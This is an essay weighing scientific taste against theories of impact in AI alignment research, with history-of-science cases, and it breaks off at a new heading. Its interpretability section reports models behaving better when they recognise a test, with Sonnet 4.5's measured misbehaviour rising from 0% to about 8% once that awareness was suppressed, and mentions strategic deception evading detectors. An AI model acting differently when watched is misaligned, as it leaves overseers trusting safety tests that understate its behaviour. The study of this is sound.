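# Should AI safety research be steered by scientific taste or by explicit theories of impact?

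## Two ways to choose what to research

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as their designers and users intend, including in situations that nobody tested. The field has many more possible projects than researchers, and the researchers disagree about how to choose. Some rely on scientific taste, a trained sense of which questions are deep and promising. Others first want a theory of impact, a stated chain of steps from the project to a safer outcome. Governments, foundations and industrial laboratories have argued over versions of this disagreement since the end of the Second World War, and much of the evidence comes from them.

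### The basic terms

Scientific taste is a researcher's trained, partly unspoken sense of which problems and explanations are worth pursuing. An experienced mechanic uses something like it when she hears two odd noises in an engine and investigates the quieter one first, without being able to say why. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, treats taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) explains that taste is slow to acquire because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. Olah therefore suggests quicker substitutes, such as asking a mentor to rate a list of ideas from one to ten. But people who learn taste from their mentors also learn their mentors' mistakes, and Olah advises readers to ask where their own community's taste has recently been wrong.

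In curiosity-led research, researchers choose the next step because they want to understand something, and the result doesn't have to be useful. For example, a home baker might notice that dough rises faster on one shelf than on another and spend three weekends finding out why, even though the bread is fine either way. Curiosity is different from taste, since a very curious person with poor taste can spend years on trivia.

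"Theory of impact" is the alignment field's variant of "theory of change," a term from development aid, and the two mean the same here. *Theory of Change* (Rogers, 2014), written for evaluators of aid programs, describes such a theory as an explanation of how activities produce a series of results that lead to the intended final impact. For example, a school that starts serving free breakfasts might reason that hungry pupils will eat them, concentrate better in the first lesson, and read better by summer. Writing this down lets anyone check each link separately. If the hungriest pupils arrive too late to eat, the plan fails at the first link.

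In a mission-directed program, managers choose research projects for their contribution to a goal fixed in advance. The OECD's definition of mission-oriented innovation policy includes well-defined objectives and a defined time frame. For example, a town council runs a small mission-directed program if it wants to halve the accidents at one junction within two years and pays for a speed survey and a lighting trial solely for that purpose.

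### Motive, criterion and chooser

Arguments about taste and impact often conflate three questions: what motivates the researcher, what criterion selects the project, and who does the selecting. Even one person can favor taste on one question and impact on another. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah expresses curiosity, describing the work as a response to a question that anyone who looks at these systems must face: what is going on in there? Yet in the conversations behind *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah listed four ways that looking inside AI models could make them safer, the first being that auditing a model before its release could catch problems.

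A curious researcher can also work inside a mission. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic examines new models for signs of bad behavior before the company releases them. Within that task, the team picks an interesting question or an odd behavior and explores it until someone works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its 2025 statement of research philosophy. The DeepMind team considers Lindsey's team unusually successful at exploratory work but doubts that many readers could relax the usual guardrails as safely.

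An official at a funding agency can also back a project on taste, and a lone academic can choose one by writing out a theory of impact. A funder who gives scientists more freedom changes who selects the projects, but the scientists may still select them for their impact, such as finding a cure for a disease. Better results under such a grant would therefore be evidence for letting researchers choose, but much weaker evidence that they should choose by taste.

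### Stokes's table

The idea that curiosity and usefulness conflict comes in large part from Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War. In his report *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), Bush asked the government to fund basic research and leave the scientists free. McNie (2005), in *Beyond the Linear Model*, describes his reasoning as a sequence in which the government funds basic research, curious scientists add to a pool of knowledge, applied researchers draw on that pool, and society gets new technologies.

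The political scientist Donald Stokes criticized this picture in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He replaced the single scale from basic to applied research with two separate questions, whether the research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it has a practical use in view.

| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr) | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur) |
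| **Does not seek it** | No name | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison) |

Bohr wanted a model of the atom and had no product in mind. Edison and his laboratory tinkered their way to a working light bulb with little interest in theory. Pasteur was fully both a scientist and an engineer. While helping French makers of wine, beer and vinegar improve their processes, he showed what microbes do in fermentation and discovered that some organisms live without oxygen. The old single scale would misplace him in the middle, as half a scientist and half an engineer, because it treats every step toward use as a step away from understanding.

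Some research falls in the bottom-left cell too. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* (Klahr, 2019) quotes Stokes's example, the systematic recording of markings and numbers behind a well-known field guide to North American birds. The people who did that work were curious about particular things and sought no general explanation.

Klahr mainly complains that readers have turned the table into a ranking. Many authors who cite it add arrows pointing toward Pasteur's corner, and one pair of education researchers called that corner the most productive. Stokes drew no arrows and did not rank the cells. He addressed Bush's sequence in a second, less famous diagram, where pure research, applied research and the mixed kind feed one another in several directions. Klahr gives the example of solid-state physics, which eventually led to the mobile phone, as in Bush's sequence, and an example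 of the reverse, in which problems with Edison's power networks eventually led to abstract mathematics about the complexity of networks.

In an essay also titled *Pasteur's Quadrant*, a reviewer on the forum LessWrong doubts that a project often has both aims at once. Pasteur's fermentation work began as an industrial problem and turned into science. His vaccine work began as the study of livestock diseases and turned into an invention after a botched experiment gave him a clue. On this view, the ability to switch quickly between science and invention deserves support. One commenter answered that the table still sorts research well when somebody proposes a project, which is the moment that matters to funders, because the proposer either has a use in mind or does not.

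Stokes's argument removes one bad reason for rejecting either taste or theories of impact, because a researcher can aim for both depth and usefulness. But many questions fall in Pasteur's corner, and the table has no rule for choosing among them.

### What interpretability researchers study

Much of the debate within alignment has been about interpretability, research that explains what a neural network computes by examining its internal workings. Researchers need it because developers don't write the rules inside a modern AI model. Instead, an automatic training process adjusts billions of numbers in the network, using huge amounts of text, until the outputs are good, and this process doesn't explain how the network produces them.

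A *neuron* is a small unit of such a network that takes in numbers from other units, combines them and passes a number on. The numbers at a given moment are the network's internal activity, and a list of several thousand of them defines a direction in a space with several thousand dimensions. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the model's computation, that this activity represents, such as "this text is in French." A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce a behavior.

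According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated things and is harder to interpret. Researchers try to undo the overlap with a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. This is a second network trained to rebuild the model's activity from a large set of parts, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each part will match one feature.

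A *probe* is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train on labeled examples to detect one chosen property in a model's internal activity. *Steering* means changing a model's behavior by adding a direction to that activity or subtracting one. For example, researchers can find a direction for politeness by subtracting the average activity on rude texts from the average on polite ones.

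Ambitious interpretability aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, or nearly so. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose and judge work by how much it helps with specific safety problems. Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, describes its move from ambitious to pragmatic work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) gives a one-sentence theory of change for the pragmatic kind: researchers who apply interpretability skills to concrete problems can quickly build monitoring and control tools that help with real safety issues, such as hidden goals. Most published theories of impact are about this short, but the links between research and impact are easier to judge when someone spells them out.

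### One project, two justifications

Suppose a researcher has a six-month project on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researcher wants to find out how a language model represents the fact that a prompt is a test.

Someone defending the project on grounds of taste would start with the early data. Suppose an SAE finds a few dozen features that activate on test-like prompts, arranged in order from exam questions to staged moral dilemmas. This might be what Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, call the signal of structure. They argue that a pattern too intricate to be noise or a fault of the instrument must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. One of their examples is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope. The question also seems deep, because it concerns how a model represents its own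 situation. Someone could give both reasons without naming a use for the research.

A theory of impact for the same project might run as follows.

1. Some models behave better when they recognize a test, so safety tests understate how often they misbehave.
2. That recognition corresponds to a direction in the model's activity, and researchers can find it.
3. Subtracting the direction makes the model behave as it would in ordinary use, without disturbing much else.
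4. Testers who subtract it therefore find misbehavior that they would have missed.
5. The developer acts on the finding, by retraining the model or delaying its release.

A real case supports several of these links. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior was 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved impeccably in them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The third link is still the weakest, because the subtraction only partly solved the problem and tampering with a model's activity may itself cause misbehavior. The fifth link depends on managers, and interpretability cannot guarantee it.

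The DeepMind team would call trustworthy safety tests for future models this project's North Star, the goal it serves. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the project also needs a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that stands in for the goal. The researcher could train a model to misbehave only when it sees no sign of a test, then score each method by how much of the misbehavior it exposes. The constant danger is Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people optimize for it. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly announce a lie. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such announcements but miss strategic deception.

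Now suppose there are two results after three months. The first is that a direction exposes as much misbehavior as anything built from the SAE, though it took only an afternoon to compute from the difference between average activity on test prompts and on ordinary ones. The second is that the SAE's parts for "test" are also active on fiction.

The researcher who goes by taste investigates why the model groups exams with fiction. Perhaps it represents something broader, such as "nothing real depends on this." The researcher who goes by the theory of impact drops the SAE, which the chain no longer needs, and spends the remaining three months on the third link, checking what else the subtraction changes and whether it works on a second model. This researcher mentions the overlap with fiction only in passing, unless they notice that it threatens the third link, because subtracting a general sense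 of unreality could change how the model handles every hypothetical question.

Both camps worry about fooling themselves, and each has an example. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and concluded that progress had been slow because they measured how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activity, not how useful it was. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, simple steering did at least as well as SAEs. The team now aims for a good signal within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and advises researchers who run out of time to find a proxy task to extend the search at most once, with a new time limit. Olah and Jermyn draw the opposite lesson from their group's work on a new way to train SAE-like networks. The summary metrics looked very promising, and the researchers discovered that they were misleading only when they inspected the features by eye. Olah and Jermyn argue that in a field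 this young, the weak point is usually whether a metric tracks the property of interest at all.

### Why the choice matters in safety research

Alignment research may have a deadline, unlike most sciences. Chemists knew about spectral lines for half a century before Bohr's model of the atom explained them, and the delay did little harm. The DeepMind team argues for pragmatic work partly because it thinks artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could plausibly arrive soon. If it does, a finding that takes twenty years to become useful would come too late for the first such systems.

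The field is also small. In a large science, a question one school finds boring will usually attract somebody else, so errors of taste partly cancel out. When a few teams train most of the newcomers, the errors add up. The DeepMind researchers stopped giving SAEs priority because the technique, although useful, did not seem to justify the effort the whole field was putting into it.

Safety findings can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, came largely from researchers who worried about safety, and it helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that open-ended curiosity was probably the main driver of AI progress until a few years ago, and would hesitate to encourage more safety researchers to follow their curiosity.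 A researcher guided only by taste has no reason to avoid a beautiful result that makes AI more dangerous. A theory of impact can account for harms as well as benefits, but only if someone foresees the harms. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has told the DeepMind team that such foresight is nearly impossible for the most important breakthroughs.

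## Can the value of research be foreseen?

People who defend taste often argue that nobody can tell in advance which research will matter most. Abraham Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave the classic version of this argument in his *Harper's* essay *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He gave most of the credit for radio to James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, who worked out the physics without caring about its use, and very little to Guglielmo Marconi, who turned it into a product. Flexner argued for abolishing the word "use," and accepted that this would free some harmless cranks and waste some money.

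In December 2025 Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, argued against theories of impact in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team had written that it wants its work to have an impact within about ten years. Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then doing so before they had a theory, and finally considering only plans that they expected to work within ten years. He called this the provocative version of his argument. His milder claim is that constantly reasoning about impact steers people away from important scientific contributions.

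Spelled out, the argument has five steps.

1. Nobody could have foreseen the benefits of the most valuable research when it began.
2. A theory of impact admits only projects whose benefits someone can foresee.
3. Choosing by theory of impact therefore filters out the most valuable research.
4. Researchers who follow their curiosity or taste find more of it.
5. The extra breakthroughs are worth more than the smaller, surer benefits that the field gives up for them.

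Flexner and Ngo mostly defend the claim about foresight. An organization that prefers taste on these grounds also has to defend the last two steps, which is harder.

### What nobody can foresee

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi recalled that he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio program in January 1945 what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the theory was forty years old and the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that science advances by steps nobody can predict, and that its practical benefits, as by-products of those steps, are "doubly unpredictable."

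Yet Polanyi and Russell could easily have said that relativity was important, even though they failed to predict an application. A funder may not need to predict one either. Vannevar Bush, in his 1945 report to the American government, thought it statistically certain that some fraction of basic research would lead to highly useful discoveries, although nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation. Fire insurers can similarly set premiums for a street without knowing which houses will burn next year.

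Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed criteria for judging whole fields in *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963). He wanted specialists to judge whether a field was ready to make progress and whether its scientists were competent. He wanted outsiders to judge whether its results would help technology, whether they would help society, and how much they would illuminate the neighboring sciences. Weinberg didn't think a government could rely on the specialists' answers alone, because they would be judging their own fields. When he tried the criteria on five fields, he rated molecular biology highly and crewed spaceflight poorly. He thought high-energy physics had excellent people but little bearing on anything else.

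The question about neighboring sciences is close to a public version of taste, because a committee can ask scientists in those fields whether they would use an answer, without having to predict an invention. The questions about technology and society do require forecasts, but about a whole field, and at that level Bush's statistical confidence has some force.

People in alignment disagree about the value of research even after it is published. Ngo, in *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, credited Chris Olah with doing more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Olah's work is approximately irrelevant to alignment. In the same exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged people to aim directly at alignment, but conceded that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of their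 work. If informed people disagree this much about published results, forecasts made before a project starts deserve little confidence. But the same disagreement makes it hard to show that researchers who follow their taste have chosen well.

Newton and Darwin are also a poor sample. Judging a method by its remembered successes is survivorship bias when nobody recorded its failures. The examples also exaggerate what the world gained from any one person's freedom. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea of natural selection independently, so without Darwin biologists would probably have waited some years for it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, notes that even a discovery made decades early may have small or unpredictable long-term consequences. Dai thinks researchers can have more predictable effects in fields such as AI safety, where getting a result a few months or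 years earlier might matter.

### How strict the filter is

The more detail a theory of impact has to contain, the more research it rules out. Maxwell could not have named a product that would come from his work, but he could easily have argued that a better account of electricity would probably help people who used electricity. An alignment researcher can likewise argue that knowing how models represent goals would help testers find bad goals, and that argument would justify a great deal of basic research. However, a requirement this loose risks admitting every project, in which case it wouldn't help anyone choose among them.

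Ngo's objection is partly psychological. He suspects that people who keep asking whether their work will have an impact within ten years feel a scarcity and tension that make deep work less likely. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it beyond the thought experiment. The objection also applies more to the time limit than to the theory of impact, since a patient funder could accept a theory in which the impact takes forty years.

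The DeepMind team defends its time limit because it believes that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter stepping stones, and that researchers move faster when they get feedback at each one. The case for Ngo's side depends on the stepping stones looking unpromising when judged by the goal, as they do in a well-known computer experiment.

### Searching without a goal

The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ran the experiment in simulated mazes and described it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks that steered a robot, using a program that repeatedly made altered copies of the better networks and discarded the worse ones. They varied what counted as better. In the ordinary version, a network did better if its robot finished closer to the goal. In *novelty search*, it did better if its robot finished far from where other robots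 had finished, and the goal played no part until a robot happened to reach it. For comparison, they also ran a version that selected networks at random.

The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the route to the goal first led away from it. Robots that the program selected for closeness to the goal therefore crowded into the dead ends. The results over 40 runs were lopsided.

| Rule for selecting networks | Runs that solved the hard maze |
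|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty | 39 of 40 |

On an easier maze, the search for closeness and the search for novelty both found a solution every time, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the search for closeness about 56,000. Stanley and Lehman later applied the lesson to science and education in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), arguing that the stepping stones to a great achievement rarely resemble it.

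The maze experiments show that following a measure of progress can work no better than chance when the path to the goal first leads away from it. This should worry anyone who relies on a proxy task. But the mazes favored novelty search in several ways, most of which don't apply to human science.

A walled maze has limited room, so a search that keeps going somewhere new will eventually cover it. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could leave the maze for empty space, novelty search succeeded in only a handful of 100 runs, as did the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. It was also possible to run many trials. Successful novelty runs on the hard maze took about 35,000 on average, while an alignment researcher might finish a few dozen projects in a career. And success was clear as soon as a robot reached the goal, whereas people took decades to see what Maxwell's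 equations were good for.

Lehman and Stanley also chose what counted as new. They compared the robots' final positions, which makes sense in a maze. If they had rewarded robots for facing in new directions, the program could have kept producing novelty without leaving the first corridor. They had to know which differences matter, and in science that knowledge is a large part of taste. The experiment therefore can't show that researchers do well without judgment.

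The goal-directed search was also crude, since it used the straight-line distance to the goal. Anyone with a floor plan would measure the distance along the corridors. A theory of impact is an attempt to draw that floor plan for research, and the mazes show how a search can fail when the plan is badly wrong.

### Whether curiosity finds the breakthroughs

If nobody can foresee the value of research, curious researchers can't either. Their choices will do better than a lottery only if the questions they find deep also tend to turn out useful. *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, from Flexner's old institute, the IAS, offers one reason to expect this. It says that pathbreaking research leads to new tools and techniques, often by unpredictable and indirect routes.

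David Bau, in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), answered the DeepMind team with the example of Galileo, who turned a telescope to the sky without a practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo had been working on the great questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed, rewrote a paragraph, and added that some questions are more important than others. On the corrected account, Galileo had something like a theory of impact, but its goal was to answer a scientific question rather than to produce something useful. He could not have guessed that Jupiter had moons, but he could see that looking at the planets might bear on whether the Earth moves. So researchers can sometimes foresee scientific importance when they can't foresee practical benefit, and the case for taste depends on their ability to do so.

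Polanyi thought good research choices came from the scientific community as a whole. He compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for a piece that fits what the others have just placed. Under a single director, he argued, the group could do only what one person can think of. This is a good argument against central planning but a weaker one against theories of impact, because each scientist could be reasoning about impact too. People doing a jigsaw also want the whole picture, while a safety researcher may need one part of it by a certain date.

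A funder who gives researchers freedom no longer has to predict which projects will be valuable, but still has to predict which researchers will do good work. Ngo himself describes this prediction as difficult.

### Breakthroughs against small steps

Even if curiosity finds more breakthroughs, they have to be worth what the field gives up for them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised this point in reply to Ngo's complaint that much of the safety field had become "marginalist" and no longer aspired to solve the problem. Shah answered that the vast majority of progress in the world happens through marginalist approaches, so anyone who thinks such approaches could work in alignment should lean toward them.

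Ngo then withdrew the word because it combined two complaints. One was about work that mainly produces political outcomes, such as memos that persuade politicians. The other was about engineering that makes models more aligned without explaining anything fundamental. Ngo wants more scientific work, which might reveal something basic about intelligence and, if it succeeds, would let people know in advance that a system is safe. Shah kept his claim and applied it to engineering, but warned that engineering in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people call science.

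Neither Shah nor Ngo counted anything, and any count would depend on how credit is divided. Engineers made thousands of small improvements to electric motors that account for much of the motor's value today, but all of them depended on the discovery of electromagnetic induction. Someone who credits each improvement to the person who made it will side with Shah, and someone who credits the discovery with everything that followed will side with Ngo.

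Shah also argued that in complex situations, modest improvements usually change the chance of success a lot when it is middling, but hardly at all when it is very low or very high. Since Ngo puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 50%, Shah found it odd that he expected so little from engineering. Ngo had already granted that engineering might reduce the risk, but he thought this would take luck and that the same work could easily do harm. The only parts of AI safety he considers robustly good are interpretability and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent). Shah thinks every part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, though he agrees that the scientific parts are less likely to. He still expects engineering to reduce risk substantially on average. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether safety engineering helps at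 all, and the history of physics or biology can't settle that.

The argument from unpredictability also leaves out harm. The commenter who saw curiosity as the main driver of AI progress, apparently Wei Dai, also blamed it for today's risk. He doubted that intuition or virtue was enough to find good strategies in a fast-changing world, and suggested that relying on them was safer when change was slow and people could learn from their mistakes. Ngo, by contrast, argued that researchers in the first decades of AI were trying to understand cognition, and that they put this on hold to pursue measurable performance when they turned to ever larger neural networks. On this account, the danger came from chasing metrics. Ngo admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the past.

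Both histories can be partly right, since the commenter also thought commercial motives had taken over in recent years. Whichever is closer to the truth, if nobody can foresee the benefits of basic research, nobody can foresee its harms either. Someone who cites unpredictability to defend free inquiry therefore needs a separate reason to expect the surprises to be good. Flexner's cranks were harmless, but a researcher who stumbles on a much better way to train AI models may cause harm.

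### How to divide the researchers

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team concedes that basic science might produce more of the rare, enormous successes. Its members disagree about how much priority to give such work, but the team wants some fraction of the field to pursue it. However, the team expects curiosity-led work to attract more researchers than its value warrants, because many find it the most appealing kind. The marginal researcher should therefore probably move toward pragmatic work.

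This reply could be correct even if every step in the argument from unpredictability is true, because it concerns the next researcher and not the whole field. It depends on how many people already do each kind of work, and the team's evidence for that is an impression of researchers' personalities and incentives. The advice would also stop applying if enough people followed it, because curiosity-led work would no longer be over-represented.

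Philosophers of science have modeled the same question. Philip Kitcher, in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), imagined a community with one problem and two methods for solving it. The chance that a method succeeds rises with the number of people who use it, but each extra person adds less. Even if everyone agrees which method is better, the community may do best when some people use the worse one.

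In a made-up example, ten researchers can each choose method A or method B. If n people use a method, it succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for A and 0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) for B. If all ten choose A, the chance of solving the problem is about 80%. Moving four of them to B lowers A's chance of success by only about one percentage point. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to about 87%.

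Kitcher suggested that vanity can help produce the right split. Researchers who care only about the truth may all join the better method, A, while one who wants credit will notice that A is crowded and consider B. If the users of a successful method share its credit equally, the ten researchers in the example settle at seven on A and three on B, where nobody gains by switching, and the community's chance of success is again about 87%. An alignment researcher can therefore reasonably work on an approach that she considers less promising than the most popular one, though the neglected approach could be either the curiosity-driven one or the pragmatic one.

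Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009) gave simulated researchers more choices. Each point on a map represented an approach to a topic, and its height represented the significance of the results. "Followers" preferred approaches that others had already tried with success, while "mavericks" avoided approaches that others had tried. Mavericks were much better at finding the peaks, and adding some to a group of followers improved the group's progress. Readers could easily take this as support for rewarding unusual taste.

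The result has not held up well. In 2015 Jason McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson found errors behind Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best strategy, and that the original model gave no good reason to divide the labor at all. Johanna Thoma objected the same year that some modeling choices were implausible. In her alternative model, a mixture of explorers and followers did help, as long as the scientists were flexible enough to move to distant approaches and knew enough about work unlike their own. The benefit of variety thus depends on how scientists move between approaches and how much they know about each other's work, which the modelers chose without measuring it in any real field. Kitcher's simpler point about diminishing returns is more secure.

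### Adding a deadline

These arguments mostly treat a discovery as equally valuable whenever it arrives, but alignment research may have a deadline. The following model is an invention, as are all its numbers, but it makes the effect of a deadline easy to see:

value = p × V × (1 − e^(−T/τ))

Here p is the chance that a project ever succeeds, T is the number of years available, V is the value of a success whose benefit arrives within those years, and τ is the mean delay before the benefit arrives. Later benefits have no value in this formula. The factor in parentheses is the chance that a successful project's benefit arrives within T years, assuming that its chance of arriving in any given year stays the same until it arrives.

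Suppose a curiosity-led project has a 2% chance of producing something worth 100 units, with a mean delay of 15 years, while a directed project has a 30% chance of producing something worth 3 units, with a mean delay of 2 years. With unlimited time, the curiosity-led project would be worth 2 units on average and the directed one 0.9. But a successful curiosity-led project has only a 28% chance of delivering its benefit within five years, compared with 92% for a successful directed project.

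| Project | 5 years | 20 years | 5 years, both delays cut fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, p = 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Curiosity-led, p = 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| **Curiosity-led, p = 0.02** | **0.57** | **1.47** | **1.62** |
| Curiosity-led, p = 0.03 | 0.85 | 2.21 | 2.43 |

With the original guess of 2%, directed work is worth more at five years, curiosity-led work is worth more at twenty, and the two are equal at about 8.8 years. This is the simplest argument for pragmatic research under short timelines, and it holds even if the biggest discoveries come from curiosity.

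In the last column, AI systems do much of the research and cut both delays to a fifth. Curiosity-led work then comes out ahead even with five years left, by 1.62 to 0.90, because most of its successes now arrive in time. This result holds only if AI labor speeds up both kinds of research equally and the deadline stays where it is. If people still need years to absorb a new theory, so that the curiosity-led delay falls only to ten years, directed work stays ahead by 0.90 to 0.79. If the same AI labor brings dangerous systems five times sooner, T shrinks along with τ, and the values return to 0.57 for curiosity-led work and 0.83 for directed work.

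The guesses about p and V matter at least as much as the deadline. Directed work wins in every column if the chance of a breakthrough is 1% instead of 2%, and curiosity-led work wins in every column if it is 3%, though only narrowly at five years. Changing V from 100 to 50 or 150 has the same effects, because the formula uses only the product of p and V. Nobody in alignment can tell a 1% chance of a breakthrough from a 3% chance, and V is even harder to estimate, since it could be negative for a discovery that mostly speeds up AI development. The delay is the easiest of the three to study, because historians can often date a discovery and its first use. Estimating p also requires a record of the curiosity-led projects that led nowhere, and few people kept one.

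## When scientists' taste succeeded and when it misled them

Few people recorded the projects that led nowhere, so arguments about taste usually rest on famous cases. Defenders of taste cite research that seemed useless but became indispensable, while critics cite beautiful ideas that dominated a field for decades. The popular versions of these stories often get details wrong.

### Radio, the positron, ciphers and hot springs

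In the 1850s James Clerk Maxwell began expressing Michael Faraday's idea of lines of force mathematically. Leading German theorists treated electric and magnetic forces as acting directly at a distance, but Maxwell preferred the idea that a medium carried them. In 1862 he used an imaginary model of that medium, made of wheels and vortices, to calculate how fast a disturbance would travel through it. Using only data from electrical measurements, he got a speed within about 2% of the measured speed of light. In 1865 he published a version of the theory that didn't depend on the model. By 1888 Heinrich Hertz had produced and detected the electromagnetic waves it predicted, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a patent on wireless telegraphy in 1896, 31 years after Maxwell's paper.

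Physicists now admire the symmetry between electricity and magnetism in Maxwell's equations, but Oliver Heaviside put the equations into their compact form only in the 1880s. Maxwell himself reached them through machinery that few physicists today would call elegant. He also did practical work, serving on a British committee that set electrical standards for the telegraph industry.

Paul Dirac's case is closer to the legend. In 1928 he wanted an equation for the electron that satisfied both quantum mechanics and special relativity. Relativity connects a particle's energy E with its momentum p and mass m, where c is the speed of light:

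E² = p²c² + m²c⁴

Other physicists had turned this formula directly into a quantum equation, but it seemed to give negative probabilities. Dirac insisted on an equation that contained E rather than E². This was possible only if the electron's wave had four components, which accounted for the electron's spin and magnetism. Until then, physicists had added these properties to the theory by hand.

However, a square root can be positive or negative, so Dirac's equation also had solutions with negative energy. He first tried to connect them with protons. In 1931, after colleagues objected that the masses didn't fit, he proposed a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge. Carl Anderson found this particle, the positron, in photographs of cosmic-ray tracks in 1932, though he wasn't trying to test Dirac's theory. Doctors began using positrons to locate brain tumors in the early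 1950s, about 25 years after the equation, and PET scanners followed in the 1970s.

Dirac drew a strong moral from such work: *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason* (McAllister, 1989) quotes him as ranking beauty in one's equations above their agreement with experiment. But his later judgments are evidence against this rule. By the end of the 1940s, quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, matched some measurements to within a few parts per million. Its calculations produced infinite values, which physicists replaced with finite ones by a procedure that broke the normal rules of mathematics. Dirac refused to accept the theory as close to the truth. He told the physicist Freeman Dyson in 1950 that he might have believed the new ideas "if they had not been so ugly," according to *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (McAllister, 1996).

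The mathematician G. H. Hardy also called beauty the first test of mathematics, and in 1940 he took comfort in the thought that number theory had no use in war. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used number theory to build a cipher. A user picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product n and another number e. Anyone can encrypt a message, written as a number m, by raising m to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by n. A theorem Leonhard Euler published in 1763 guarantees that raising this remainder to a suitable secret power d, and again keeping the remainder, recovers m.

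For example, the primes 3 and 11 give n = 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 work as a pair. The message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. Raising 31 to the seventh power and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. The cipher's security depends on how hard it is to work out the two primes from n, since anyone who knows them can calculate d. Euler's theorem was 214 years old when it was put to this use, though the cipher would have had little practical use before computers. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same system in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997.

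In the 1960s Thomas Brock, a microbiologist at Indiana University, became curious about what lived in Yellowstone's hot springs. In 1966 he and an undergraduate, Hudson Freeze, isolated *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium that thrives at around 70°C. Its enzymes have to survive that heat. In 1983 Kary Mullis, at the biotechnology company Cetus, thought of the polymerase chain reaction, a way to copy a chosen stretch of DNA. Heat separates the two strands, short pieces of DNA attach to each strand after cooling, and an enzyme called a polymerase builds each strand's missing partner. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one molecule into about a billion.

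At first, the heating in each cycle of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) destroyed the enzyme, so someone had to add more every time. In 1986 Cetus switched to a heat-resistant polymerase from *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium Brock and Freeze had isolated twenty years earlier, and PCR became easy to automate.

In all four cases, people with a practical aim completed the work. Marconi wanted to send messages, doctors wanted to find tumors, Rivest and his colleagues wanted a cipher, and Cetus wanted a better laboratory method. The cases support leaving some researchers free to follow their taste, but they show how much directed work the results needed before anyone could use them.

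### Vortex atoms

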